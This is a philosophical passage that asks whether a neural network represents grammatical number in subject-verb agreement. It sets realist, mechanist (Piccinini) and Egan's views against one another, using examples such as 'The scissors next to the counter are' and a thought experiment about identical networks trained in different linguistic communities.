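Suppose a network passes these tests for agreement. A direction in one layer separates singular subjects from plural ones, swapping values along it changes the verb, and the direction still predicts the verb in new kinds of sentence. Egan, mechanists, and realists about content would each still require something different before saying that the network represents grammatical number.

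A realist holds that what the direction represents doesn't depend on our purposes. Harding's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation are a natural place to start, and Geiger and colleagues adopt them. They also think it sensible to require, as Shea does, that a representation play a central part in how the system generalizes. The realist then has to rule out other contents. In "The keys next to the counter are", the subject is grammatically plural and refers to several objects, so the direction could represent either grammatical number or quantity. In "The scissors next to the counter are", the subject is also grammatically plural, but there may be only one pair of scissors. If the direction indicates plural here and the verb is plural, the content is more likely to be grammatical number than quantity.

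Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose the network sometimes writes "is" after "The keys next to the counter" because "counter" is singular. An algorithm that uses the nearest noun in just these sentences would fit the network better than the rule in a grammar book. Judged by that algorithm, the network has represented everything correctly. Geiger and colleagues recognize that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network less accurately. They suggest that this preference could be justified if the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, or if the simpler algorithm is better at predicting new cases. A realist can appeal to the first reason because it is a fact about the system, but the second depends partly on what we want to predict.

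A mechanist such as Piccinini can say that the network computes the verb's form without having to decide whether the network represents anything. The mechanist needs an account of which parts set the direction, which later parts respond to it, and whether doing so is their function. The search for the parts of GPT-2 Small that pass on the position of a name is work of this kind. If training gives the parts their function, the mechanist may judge some errors differently from the realist. People write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and a network that sometimes repeats the mistake may be predicting text as training shaped it to do.

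Egan requires the direction to help cause the right choice of verb, and her theory proper would describe what changes its value and how later layers respond. On her view, calling the direction a representation of grammatical number is a gloss that connects these facts to the ability we want to explain. If the evidence doesn't show whether the direction tracks the number of the subject or the number of the first noun, she can use whichever description suits the explanation. The realist has to find a sentence in which the two differ and test which one the direction tracks, or accept that the content is indeterminate.

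The mechanist, Egan and the realist would all reject the gender rule, since the model doesn't use gender to choose its verbs. They disagree about an exact copy of the network in different surroundings. Another community could have texts identical to ours but use "keys" to mean a single distant key and "are" as the verb for distant things. A network trained on their texts could have the same weights as one trained on ours. The mechanist would find the same mechanism in both networks, and Egan could keep the same theory and write a new gloss. A realist would have to say either that two identical networks represent different things, or that the content was only "noun that takes *are*", which is less than linguists mean by grammatical number.
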